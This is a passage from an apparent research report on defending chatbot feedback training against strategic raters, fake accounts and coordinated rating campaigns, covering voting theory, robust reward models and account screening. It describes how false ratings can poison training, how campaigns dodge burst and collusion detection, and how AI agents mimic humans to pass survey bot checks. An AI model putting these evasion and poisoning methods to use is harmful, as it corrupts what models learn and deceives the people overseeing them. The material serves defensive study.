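| 0, 6, 6 (one exaggerated) | 4 | 6 |

The exaggeration lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 that the critic thinks is right. The median, the middle value when the ratings are sorted, stays at 6.

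The median is strategyproof when opinions lie on one line, with each person having an ideal result and liking other results less the further they are from it in either direction. If the median is above your ideal, your honest rating is below the median, so lowering your rating changes nothing. Raising it above the median can only push the median up, away from what you want. The reverse holds if the median is below your ideal.

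*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) explains strategyproof rules in terms of menus. Other people's reports determine the menu of possible results, and your own report only picks your favourite from it. If two people enter 4 and 8, a third can move the median anywhere between 4 and 8 but no further, and an honest rating already gets it as close to their ideal as possible. In the example above, both others entered 6, so the critic's menu contains only 6.

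Chatbot users usually give a thumbs up or down or choose between two answers, which leaves less room for exaggeration than a scale from 0 to 10. But they can still rate more often than they otherwise would, or choose more consistently. Suppose 50 users slightly prefer short answers and choose them 60% of the time, while 50 others strongly prefer long answers and choose short ones only 5% of the time. Short answers win 32.5% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores long answers higher. If the first 50 users exaggerate by always choosing the short answer, short answers win 52.5% and get the higher score.

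Raters can also misreport their opinion of answers that have no chance of winning. In the earlier example with three answers about planets, 60 of 100 raters preferred Mercury, but the explained Venus answer came first because the reward model ranked answers by Borda count. If 21 of those 60 pretended to prefer the single word "Venus" to the explained answer, Mercury would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats annotators who understand the aggregation rule as strategic.

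Raters need to know roughly how other people will rate and how the company combines the ratings to plan a lie like this. Chatbot users know neither, so such lies are risky. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on this ignorance, just as security experts warn against relying on attackers' ignorance of how a computer system works. Users who always choose short answers don't need this knowledge.

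### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that almost no voting rule is strategyproof. Their theorem applies to any rule that meets these conditions:

- It chooses a single winner, without using chance.
- It lets every voter rank the options in any order.
- At least three options can win, depending on the votes.

A rule of this kind is strategyproof, meaning that no voter ever has a reason to lie, only if the same voter's favourite always wins (a dictatorship).

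The median avoids this result because it is used where some rankings are ruled out. Someone whose opinions lie on one line couldn't like both 0 and 10 but hate 5. A majority vote between Mercury and Venus avoids it because there are only two options. But a chatbot can give a huge number of answers, which differ in content, length and tone, so companies can rarely count on either exception.

Randomness helps to some extent. In a *random dictatorship*, the company chooses each answer by picking a rater at random and using that rater's favourite. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a rater's report only matters when the company picks them, and then they get what they asked for. However, if 1% of raters want to hear that the Earth is flat, the chatbot will say so 1% of the time.

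In another approach, the company holds a separate vote on each question and ignores how strongly people feel. Voting against your own preference on one question then can't help you on any other. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this approach is strategyproof if each question has two possible answers and people's benefits are weighted sums of known features. But the approach makes the Pell Grant problem worse, because a majority vote would remove the grant from the chatbot's answers altogether.

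### One strategic rater

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied what these limits mean for RLHF. In their setting, k raters each compare a fixed set of answer pairs. Every answer has known features, such as brevity and warmth, and each rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. Honest raters' choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Strategic raters choose as if they had different weights, to change what the trained model does. The company wants the model with the highest average reward under the raters' true weights.

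One of their examples has two raters and two answers. Suppose Carla cares only about brevity and David only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the company trains the model to give A. But if Carla pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, her false dislike cancels David's preference, and A appears to be worth 0.5 and B 0.75. The company then trains the model to give B, which raises Carla's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers David's from 0.5 to 0.

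This lie works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each rater's weights separately and maximizes total reward using cautious estimates. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help whoever is worst off.

A single liar can do much more damage in a larger group. Suppose 100 raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.01, and one rater cares only about emojis, with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.9999 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on emojis and 0.99995 on British spelling, which nobody cares about. With honest reports, A is worth 0.9999 in total and B only 0.01. But if the emoji fan claims to care only about British spelling, with a weight of 1, B appears to be worth 0.99995 and narrowly wins. Choosing B instead of A lowers the true total by 99% and gains the liar 0.01.

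Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the loss can get arbitrarily close to 100%. However, their example requires the honest raters' preferences to be so mild that together they count for no more than one rater at full strength. If each of the 100 had a weight of 0.02, the lie would fail.

They also proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of the best model's reward, where k is the number of raters. That is 90% with 10 raters and 99.9% with 1,000.

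The proof turns training into an election. If every answer has a feature of its own, raters can rank the answers in any order, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires. A strategyproof training method then amounts to a strategyproof voting rule, so either one rater decides everything or the method only ever chooses between the same two answers. Both can go badly wrong:

- *One rater decides.* Suppose this rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer and 0.99 from another. The favourite is worthless to everyone else, while the other answer gives each of them a reward of 1. The method chooses the favourite, for a total of 1, although the other answer would have provided nearly k.
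- *Only two answers can win.* Both may be worthless to everyone, while a third answer would have pleased them all.

Choosing a rater at random doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of 1,000 raters has a different favourite that is worthless to the others, and all of them share a second choice that they like almost as much. The randomly chosen rater will always pick their own favourite, even though the shared second choice would be about 1,000 times as good in total.

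These cases are extreme. If all raters had the same favourite, a random dictatorship would choose it and lose nothing. The theorem shows that no strategyproof method can guarantee good results for every possible group of raters, but a particular company's loss might be small.

### Taking the median of people's rewards

Since exact strategyproofness is so costly, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, which under further assumptions leaves raters little to gain by lying. It has four steps:

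1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each rater's choices, using the weights that make those choices most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a *confidence set* of weights that are plausible given how many choices the rater made.
3. Take one plausible set of weights from each rater and find the median weight for each feature. Do this for every combination, to get the full range of possible medians.
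4. Work out how well each possible version of the chatbot would do under the least favourable of those medians, and train the version that does best.

In the example with 101 raters, the median weight on British spelling would be zero whatever the emoji fan claimed. A rater can still exaggerate a true preference, but this does no harm because the method responds mainly to whether the median weight on a feature is positive or negative.

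For the method to work, the company must be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. If more accurate answers were always longer, for example, a rater could gain by lying about their preference for length to influence accuracy. The answer pairs must also vary enough in every feature to reveal each rater's weights.

Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can turn a positive median into a negative one. The most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. To reduce this limit to a tenth of its size, every rater would have to make 100 times as many comparisons.

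The guarantee on the quality of the trained model is harder to use. It limits the loss to the sum of two terms, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). Doubling the number of raters reduces the first term by about 30% but doubles the second, unless each rater also makes four times as many comparisons. The sum is only an upper limit, so the true loss may be much smaller.

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the loss disappears with enough raters and comparisons, because the median weight approaches the average one. This is true if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels much more strongly than everyone else. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of users gain 1 from a mention of the grant and 80% lose 0.1. The average is a gain of 0.12 but the median is a loss of 0.1, so a method based on the median would leave out the grant, however many users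 take part.

These assumptions poorly match the conditions in which deployed chatbots collect ratings. The method needs many comparisons from each rater, but most users rarely rate anything. It also requires linking each person's ratings, which is difficult once a company has separated feedback from accounts. Commercial reward models are large neural networks, with no short list of features that a company could adjust one at a time. Chatbot users also write their own prompts, so they can choose what to rate as well as how to rate it.

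### Paying for honest ratings

Payment rules can also discourage lies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses rules modelled on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes the others. When Carla's lie changed the model's answer from A to B, she gained 0.25 and David lost 0.5. Under such a rule she would have to pay 0.5, so the lie would leave her worse off.

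The survey also covers *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. This is useful when nobody can check who is right. In one version, the Bayesian truth serum, participants also predict how others will answer, and the organiser pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. Payments can also encourage effort. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models annotators who may be lazy as well as dishonest.

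Such schemes suit paid annotators, because the company knows who they are and already pays them. It can also test them on questions with known answers and stop hiring those who do badly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes such contracts and tests as infeasible with ordinary, anonymous users, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

If a company charged users for ratings that affected other people, most would probably stop rating. Paying them would give people a reason to open extra accounts. To keep raters honest, the payment would also have to exceed what they could gain by lying, which could be a lot for a business that wants the chatbot to recommend its product.

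### Algorithmic collective action

One user has hardly any influence on a model trained on a million ratings, so most people have little reason to rate strategically on their own. An organised group has more reason to do so. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large a share of a platform's users must cooperate to change what its software learns. It looks mainly at classifiers, which are programs that label items such as résumés.

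In their main strategy, members of the group add an unusual signal to their own data, such as a rare symbol in a résumé, and attach the label they want. The classifier learns to associate the two, and then gives that label to any résumé with the symbol. *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the guarantee for a platform that trains the best possible classifier:

success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

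Here α is the group's share of all users, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Suppose the symbol appears in one ordinary résumé in 10,000 and the group makes up 0.1% of users. Then ξ(1 − α)/α is 0.0001 × 999, or about 0.1, so the strategy works at least 90% of the time. Among résumés with the symbol, the group's outnumber everyone else's by ten to one. If the symbol appeared in one ordinary résumé in ten, half of all users would have to join to get the same guarantee.

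Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to label the résumés with ten computing skills. The strategy worked almost perfectly when members changed the text and labels of fewer than 100 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed to change a few hundred. The group could also be smaller if the model was better trained, or if the researchers randomised some of other people's labels to make them less informative.

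The formula doesn't apply directly to chatbots that learn from ratings. A group of users could put a rare phrase in their prompts and reward a particular answer, but this would only affect people who used the phrase. On ordinary questions, the group's ratings would still have to compete with everyone else's.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that, for some simpler kinds of training, a group can make the platform adopt any model that fits other people's data almost as well as the best model. If something similar is true of ratings, groups have the most influence on matters that other users hardly care about.

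Later studies examine more realistic groups. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows members how to estimate their chance of success before they change any data, which matters if changing it could get them into trouble. It also concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. A likely reason is that the same share of users on a larger platform means more people, who can pool more data to plan with.

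Groups can also interfere with each other. In experiments on classifying text and recommending items, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group with a success rate of almost 100% on its own could fall to nearly 25% when another group was active. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, which also concerns classifiers, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on what a group can achieve when it has only partial knowledge of the others. If chatbots behave similarly, rating campaigns by flat-Earth believers and debunkers might largely cancel each other out.

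Groups also have to persuade people to take part. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) points to the problem of free-riding, in which people leave the work to others because they will benefit either way. Everyone would benefit from an improved chatbot answer, including people who never rated it.

### When coordination is legitimate

Hardt and colleagues think users and workers may legitimately coordinate the data they supply to platforms to serve their own interests, just as platforms use that data to pursue theirs. They therefore do not regard the groups they study as attackers. They have in mind freelancers and delivery workers, who have little other influence over the software that determines how much work they get.

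This defence is weaker when the harm falls on other users. If a hidden symbol makes a classifier label some freelancers as highly skilled, clients may hire them instead of more skilled freelancers who don't know about the symbol. The group would then be taking work from people in the same position as its members.

A campaign to correct a harmful answer is easier to defend. Cleaners, for example, might give a thumbs-down to an answer that recommended mixing bleach and vinegar, which releases chlorine gas. Or suppose a chatbot tells people with coeliac disease that they can eat spelt, which is a kind of wheat and contains gluten. A patients' association asks its members to put the question to the chatbot and rate the answer, and 200 of them give it a thumbs-down from their own accounts. Now suppose a bakery that sells spelt bread opens 200 fake accounts and gives the same answer a thumbs-up.

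Both campaigns produce 200 similar ratings in a short time. Whether they are legitimate depends partly on what ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, which can also be applied to users:

- *Extension*: annotators apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. The patients help with this if the company wants accurate medical answers, and the bakery works against it.
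- *Evidence*: ratings help the company find out what is true or good. Two hundred patients who all read the same newsletter provide little more evidence than one, but they are right about spelt, and the company can check. The bakery's ratings are no evidence at all.
- *Authority*: raters have a right to a say in how the chatbot behaves. Patients who organise are then like citizens who sign a petition, while the bakery has taken 200 votes when it was entitled to one at most.

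Fake accounts also defeat rules that resist exaggeration. The median is strategyproof, but it isn't what Conitzer and colleagues call *false-name-proof*, which means that nobody can benefit from taking part under several names. In the example with ratings of 3, 6 and 6, the critic couldn't move the median by lying, but can lower it from 6 to 3 by opening two more accounts and entering an honest 3 from each.

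A ban on fake accounts wouldn't prevent all misleading ratings. The bakery could pay 200 real people to approve the answer from their own accounts, and their ratings would be just as worthless as evidence. The patients could also rate strategically, though for a good cause. If they gave a thumbs-down to everything the chatbot said about food to get the company's attention, the reward model might learn to penalise sound advice about diet.

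Coordination is therefore most clearly legitimate when real people each rate once, report what they actually think, and are open about having organised. The company may find it hard to check any of this from the ratings alone. If it discards every sudden cluster of similar ratings, it will lose the patients' warning along with the bakery's campaign.

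## Screening accounts and ratings before training

Besides the ratings themselves, a company may know when someone opened an account, which device they use, what else they have rated and what they typed before rating. These details could help it tell the coeliac patients from the bakery with 200 fake accounts, but only if it checks them before separating the feedback from the user's ID. AI companies say little about how they screen users' ratings, so most of the evidence comes from leaderboards, online surveys and an older Meta chatbot.

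### Whether a person is behind the account

A login and a bot test stop the cheapest campaigns, in which a simple program opens accounts and rates answers. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Chatbot Arena had commercial bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a way of detecting malicious users before it began to add a login.

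AI agents, which use a language model to operate a web browser, are harder to stop. The best evidence comes from online surveys, where people are paid to answer and so have a reason to automate the work. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built to answer as an invented person with a given age, income and education. It remembers its earlier answers, imitates human mouse movements and types one key at a time, with occasional typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

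Better tests can catch most such agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents, 211 people who took the survey in person, and respondents from seven survey platforms. Five worked well, and the most effective looked for signs such as an unusually even typing rhythm or too few keystrokes. Others hid an instruction in transparent text that only software would read, or set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people.

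| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Five other platforms | 8.6–19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Agents built by experts who hadn't seen the tests | 100% |

Some of the respondents who failed the tests on the platforms may be people who looked up answers or pasted text. But one expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that they never caught. The agent didn't attempt Google's reCAPTCHA test. It cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money.

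The bakery wouldn't need to make a profit on each rating. In the earlier example, 21 false ratings were enough to reverse a 60/40 split among 100 honest raters, and at $6.23 each they would cost about $131. The agents that failed the tests had also been built without knowledge of them, so a company that publishes its bot checks makes them easier to beat.

Researchers disagree about how common AI respondents are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The flagged responses were poor, which suggests they came from older scripts rather than modern AI. However, Prolific funded the study and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detector.

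Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing a single survey's checks is much easier than going undetected on a platform that follows each account over time, checks its device and looks for unusual patterns across accounts. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. A chatbot company could make the same checks on its users, but it would often have less behaviour to examine, because a thumbs-up takes one click, although the user also has to type a prompt.

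### Proof of personhood

A company could ask each rater for a *personhood credential*, which proves that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing who they are. The company then wouldn't have to recognise AI behaviour. In one design, an issuer such as a government office checks each person once and gives them a single credential. The person's phone uses it to produce a code that is always the same for one chatbot but different for every other service. If the bakery's owner opened a second account, the company would see the same code again but couldn't trace it to a name. A company that removes user IDs could also use the code to count each person's ratings.

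The main argument for credentials is that they would make large campaigns harder to run. The bakery would need 200 willing people instead of 200 email addresses, however good AI agents became. Some indirect evidence that this works comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the platforms with the fewest failures had enrolment procedures that seemed to keep anyone from launching many agents at once.

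People who pass an identity check can still sell or lend their credentials, or let an AI do the work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, people have bought and sold MTurk worker ID numbers through Facebook posts. Prolific advertises that it checks participants' identities, but in a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of its participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, but an identity check can't rule out that they did.

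Credentials would also exclude people who have no documents or don't trust the issuer, and many others wouldn't go through an identity check just to leave a thumbs-up. If 90 of the 100 honest raters in the earlier example stopped rating, the remaining ten might split six to four in favour of Venus. It would then take only three false ratings to put Mercury ahead, instead of 21. A small group of friends could supply those, though each would have to come from a different person.

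### How many ratings an account may give

A cap on ratings per account stops a single user from supplying most of the ratings on a topic. The attack by Hilel and colleagues used 200 false ratings, so with a cap of ten per account for each training run, the attacker would need 20 accounts. Few honest users would notice the cap, since most rarely rate anything.

The cap protects much less when the attack needs few ratings. Three accounts could supply the 21 ratings that put Mercury ahead. A stricter rule, one rating per account on each topic, would require 21 accounts, but the company would have to decide which questions count as the same topic. Neither rule would affect 200 people who each give one rating, whether they are patients or people paid by the bakery.

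A company can also limit the number of prompts each account can send. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* simulated a leaderboard attack in which the attacker sent 206,000 prompts to cast 3,127 votes. With a limit of 100 prompts a day per account, this would take 69 accounts about a month.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that leaderboards should also limit how many comparisons people can view without voting, because attackers skip those that don't include their chosen model. This wouldn't work for chatbots, where users normally leave answers unrated. An attacker who rated one answer in 66, as in that simulation, would still rate about 15 times as often as the average user of Meta's chatbot.

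### Bursts and matching accounts

A careless campaign produces a sudden burst of activity. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a podiatry survey for which researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. A chatbot company could easily notice a similar jump in ratings on one subject.

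A group can avoid creating a burst by spreading out its false ratings. If a question receives one honest rating a day, 21 false ratings in an hour will stand out, but one every five days will probably go unnoticed. Honest users also produce bursts, for instance when a newspaper reports that a chatbot has recommended spelt to people with coeliac disease. A burst is therefore a good reason to examine the ratings, but it is not enough to justify deleting them.

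The company can also look for accounts that often rate the same things in the same way. X does this in Community Notes, where volunteers rate short notes that correct misleading posts. But an organiser can give each account a different rating history. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 existing notes as if they held different views. The scoring formula then placed them across most of the range of opinion among real users. If such accounts later agreed about one note, they would look like people who normally disagree. The simulation didn't test whether X's search for matching accounts would have caught them.

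This kind of search has less data to compare in chatbot ratings. Similar records are suspicious when two accounts have each given 100 ratings, but not when each has given only one. The company would have to rely on other signs, such as shared devices, accounts opened on the same day or identical prompts. The bakery's fake accounts might share all three, while 200 people it had paid to use their own accounts might share only the prompt. The patients might also have identical prompts, copied from their newsletter.

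Fleisig and colleagues propose testing leaderboard voters by the effect of their votes. Honest votes should sometimes help a given model and sometimes hurt it, so someone whose votes always help the same model is suspicious. They acknowledge that the test can miss a campaign spread across many people, or a voter who is dishonest only some of the time.

### Staged conversations

Someone who wants to plant an invented fact usually has to put it into the conversation first, because the chatbot has no other source for it. A company could discard a rating if the claim in the answer first appeared in the user's message, or if the user told the chatbot what to write. This would stop a group from planting facts about an invented animal by supplying them in the prompt. A group could still reward answers that call Mercury the hottest planet or contain insecure code, because the chatbot sometimes produces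 these without being told to.

Chatbot Arena similarly discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name, because people may try to find out which model they are voting for. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's name or its maker more than 90% of the time for all seven models tested. But an attacker could evade the filter by asking for the name in code, or by recognising the model's wording in a conversation that looks normal.

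Many honest conversations also contain false claims or instructions about what to write. A student might paste in a claim and ask whether it is true, and a novelist might want a character who believes the Earth is flat. Discarding ratings from such conversations would do little harm if the company wanted to improve factual answers, but the company would lose useful information about role-play and creative writing. Discarding them would also remove some of the praise that Liu and colleagues found after users had got a model to ignore its safety rules.

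### Finding helpers and trolls

A company can also judge how reliable raters are by comparing their ratings with evidence it trusts more, such as a reference work or an annotator's judgement. Someone who has approved many wrong answers is probably unreliable on questions the company can't check. When the company already has a reliable answer to a question, it can score the chatbot directly and doesn't need users' ratings.

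Meta's researchers worked on this problem before ChatGPT was released. In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The company wanted to retrain the chatbot on large batches of what users wrote. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) says this would require learning methods that could withstand hostile users.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested several methods on simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. Another kind, called gaslight trolls, submitted only disguised abuse and labelled it safe.

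The methods needed no list of correct answers. To check one part of the data, they trained a model on the rest and compared its predictions with the users' labels. Some methods then removed individual labels that disagreed with the prediction, while others removed everything from users who disagreed too often. One method combined the two kinds of evidence in a score:

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

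Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the label itself counts, and trust is the probability the model gave to the user's label. With α = 0.5, a label with a trust of 0.4 gets a score of 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.3 if they average 0.2. If the company kept only labels that scored above 0.5, it would keep the label in the first case and remove it in the second.

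The table shows how often the final model misjudged new messages.

| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

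The best method removed ordinary trolls almost perfectly, but they were easy to identify because most of their labels were wrong. An account that gives ten honest ratings for every false one will disagree with a good check only about 9% of the time. A group could use such accounts to place 21 false ratings among 210 honest ones.

All four filters in the table increased the damage from gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because nobody else had labelled this kind of message correctly. The filters would have the same weakness against a campaign about an obscure product. If all the ratings of the product come from the attackers, a model trained on some of those ratings will predict the others, and the filter will treat them as reliable.

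### From BlenderBot to separate reward models

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to BlenderBot's real users. They estimated that about 30% of participants had hostile conversations or sent toxic messages, but much of their feedback seemed sincere. In hostile conversations, crowdworkers rated as good 81% of the answers that users had liked, compared with 77% of the answers that received no feedback. A company that discarded all these users' ratings would therefore lose useful information.

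Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on different data and tested them on answers about which three annotators agreed.

| Training data | Correctly judged good or bad | Correctly judged safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' thumbs, without suspicious users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements and filtered thumbs | 89.2% | 87.6% |

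Removing suspicious users improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Training on crowdworkers' judgements instead improved it by about eight points, even though there were only about 23,000 of these judgements, compared with 94,000 thumbs ratings. The test somewhat favours crowdworkers because annotators also supplied its correct answers. Adding the filtered thumbs ratings to the crowdworkers' judgements made the model slightly better at judging quality but worse at judging safety.

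The finished chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good answers 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. Its reward model had learned from crowdworkers and safety datasets as well as users, so the improvement doesn't show that filtering trolls was enough.

Meta's later work on heart reactions relied less on filtering. Han and colleagues tried a filter, but it brought only a marginal improvement. They therefore kept the adversarial examples, partly to avoid introducing new biases, and relied on the separate safety reward. They had designed the filter for ratings that penalised proper refusals, so its poor result is weak evidence about how filters would perform against organised campaigns.

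Other researchers now use richer feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes training models on users' comments and long-term conversation histories. Its experiments used a fixed dataset, and it lists safer reward models among the improvements still needed.

### Honest raters who look like trolls

Every filter sometimes removes honest people. In the experiment with ordinary trolls, the best method found 83% of the troll data, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data. These figures imply that it discarded more than half of the dataset. The model still improved, because losing honest labels did less harm than keeping false ones.

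When fake accounts are rare, most of the accounts a filter removes may belong to honest people. Suppose 100,000 accounts rate answers and 1% of them are fake. If a check catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 2.4% of the honest ones, the error rate in the survey tests, it will remove 900 fake accounts and 2,376 honest ones.

| | Accounts | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
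| Honest | 99,000 | 2,376 | 96,624 |

About 73% of the removed accounts are honest, but the filter reduces the share of fake accounts from 1% to 0.1%. If 20% of accounts had been fake, as might happen on a topic under attack, only about 10% of the removed accounts would have been honest. A strict filter therefore makes sense where there are other signs of a campaign, and a lenient one elsewhere.

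The filter's errors do more harm if they fall disproportionately on one group. Suppose 2,000 of the honest raters are experts who often disagree with the crowd, and half of the 2,376 errors fall on them. The filter would then remove 59% of the experts but only about 1% of the other honest raters.

Filters that compare each user with other users are likely to make this mistake. If most raters believe that Mercury is the hottest planet, a model trained on their ratings will predict approval for that answer, and an astronomer who keeps giving it a thumbs-down will look like a troll. If 60 of 100 honest raters prefer Mercury and the filter removes half of the 40 who correctly prefer Venus, Mercury's support rises from 60% to 75%. With β = 0.5 and both answers equally likely at the start, the trained model would answer Mercury 90% of the time instead of 69%.

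Wrongly removing even a few ratings can change a close result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models rank highest on a leaderboard.

A company could reduce these errors by setting suspicious ratings aside instead of deleting them, and by having staff check a random sample against other evidence. In the illustration, a sample of 200 removed accounts would include about 145 honest ones. Reviewers could also check whether the filter had removed unusually many people on one side of a question. If it had removed both the patients and the bakery's accounts, a doctor could confirm that spelt contains gluten, and the company could restore the patients' ratings.

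## Scoring rules that resist organised groups

Some false ratings will get past any screen, so how the company combines the remaining ratings also matters. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should choose their aggregation rule deliberately, since the default is opaque and can be flawed. To resist an organised group, the company can limit each rating's influence, give more weight to reliable raters, ask people to predict each other's answers, or require approval from people who usually disagree.

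### Trimmed averages

A cap on ratings per person limits influence, but it doesn't help when every false rating comes from a different person. The median and the *trimmed average* can still help. A trimmed average leaves out a fixed number of the highest and lowest ratings. Suppose an answer warns people with coeliac disease against spelt, and eight honest users rate it 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The bakery then adds ratings of 0 from fake accounts.

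| False ratings of 0 | Ordinary average | Average without the two highest and two lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Two | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Four | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Trimming almost cancels the effect of two false ratings, but not of four, because two of the zeros remain in the average. It doesn't help when users choose between two answers. If 21 false ratings have put Mercury ahead of Venus by 61 to 60, dropping 20 ratings from each end still leaves Mercury ahead by 41 to 40.

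### Training that expects false ratings

A reward model can apply the same idea to ratings of many different answers. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker has seen the whole dataset and altered up to a share ε of it, including the answers as well as the choices. Their method fits the reward model to the 1 − ε of the ratings that agree with it best:

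1. Start with a provisional reward model and calculate how probable it makes each recorded choice.
2. Set aside the share ε with the lowest probabilities.
3. Refit the reward model to the rest, and repeat until the fit hardly improves.

This works well if the false ratings contradict a pattern in the honest ones. If thousands of ratings show that users prefer accurate answers about astronomy, a hundred ratings favouring inaccurate answers will look improbable and be discarded.

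Mandal and colleagues proved limits on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. These limits depend on ε and on how well the ratings cover the possible answers.

| What the ratings cover | The limit grows roughly with | Effect of cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature of the answers | ε | limit about 100 times smaller |
| The answers a good model would give | ε^(1/4) | about 3 times smaller |
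| The same, plus a further condition on those answers' average features | √ε | 10 times smaller |

The table doesn't give a safe value of ε, because each limit also includes constants that grow with the number of features. In the first row, the ratings must vary enough in every feature, and the variation needed rises with ε. The proofs cover rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world, a simple artificial environment, and left language models to future work.

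Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every rating but let the reward model explain some of them as errors. They add an error term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each rating:

chance of the recorded choice = σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer + error)

The function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. The penalty λ keeps most of the errors at zero.

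In ordinary training, surprising ratings have the most influence. If the reward model gave the rater's choice a 90% chance, that rating's influence on the scores is 0.1; at 10%, it is 0.9. Bukharin and colleagues' formula implies that no rating's influence can exceed λ. With λ = 0.2, the surprising rating's influence falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

They proved that the learned rewards can be about as accurate as those learned from clean data if the number of false ratings grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, the guarantee would cover a dataset that grew from 10,000 ratings to a million while the false ones rose from 100 to 1,000. If a group always supplied 1% of the ratings, collecting more data would not remove the error.

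In tests on three simulated robots, they reversed the comparisons in which one movement was most clearly better. The table shows each robot's performance as a percentage of its performance with the true reward.

| Share of comparisons reversed | Ordinary training | With error terms |
|---|---|---|
| About 6% | 94%, 88%, 19% | 90%, 92%, 29% |
| About 13% | 84%, 75%, 15% | 87%, 82%, 19% |
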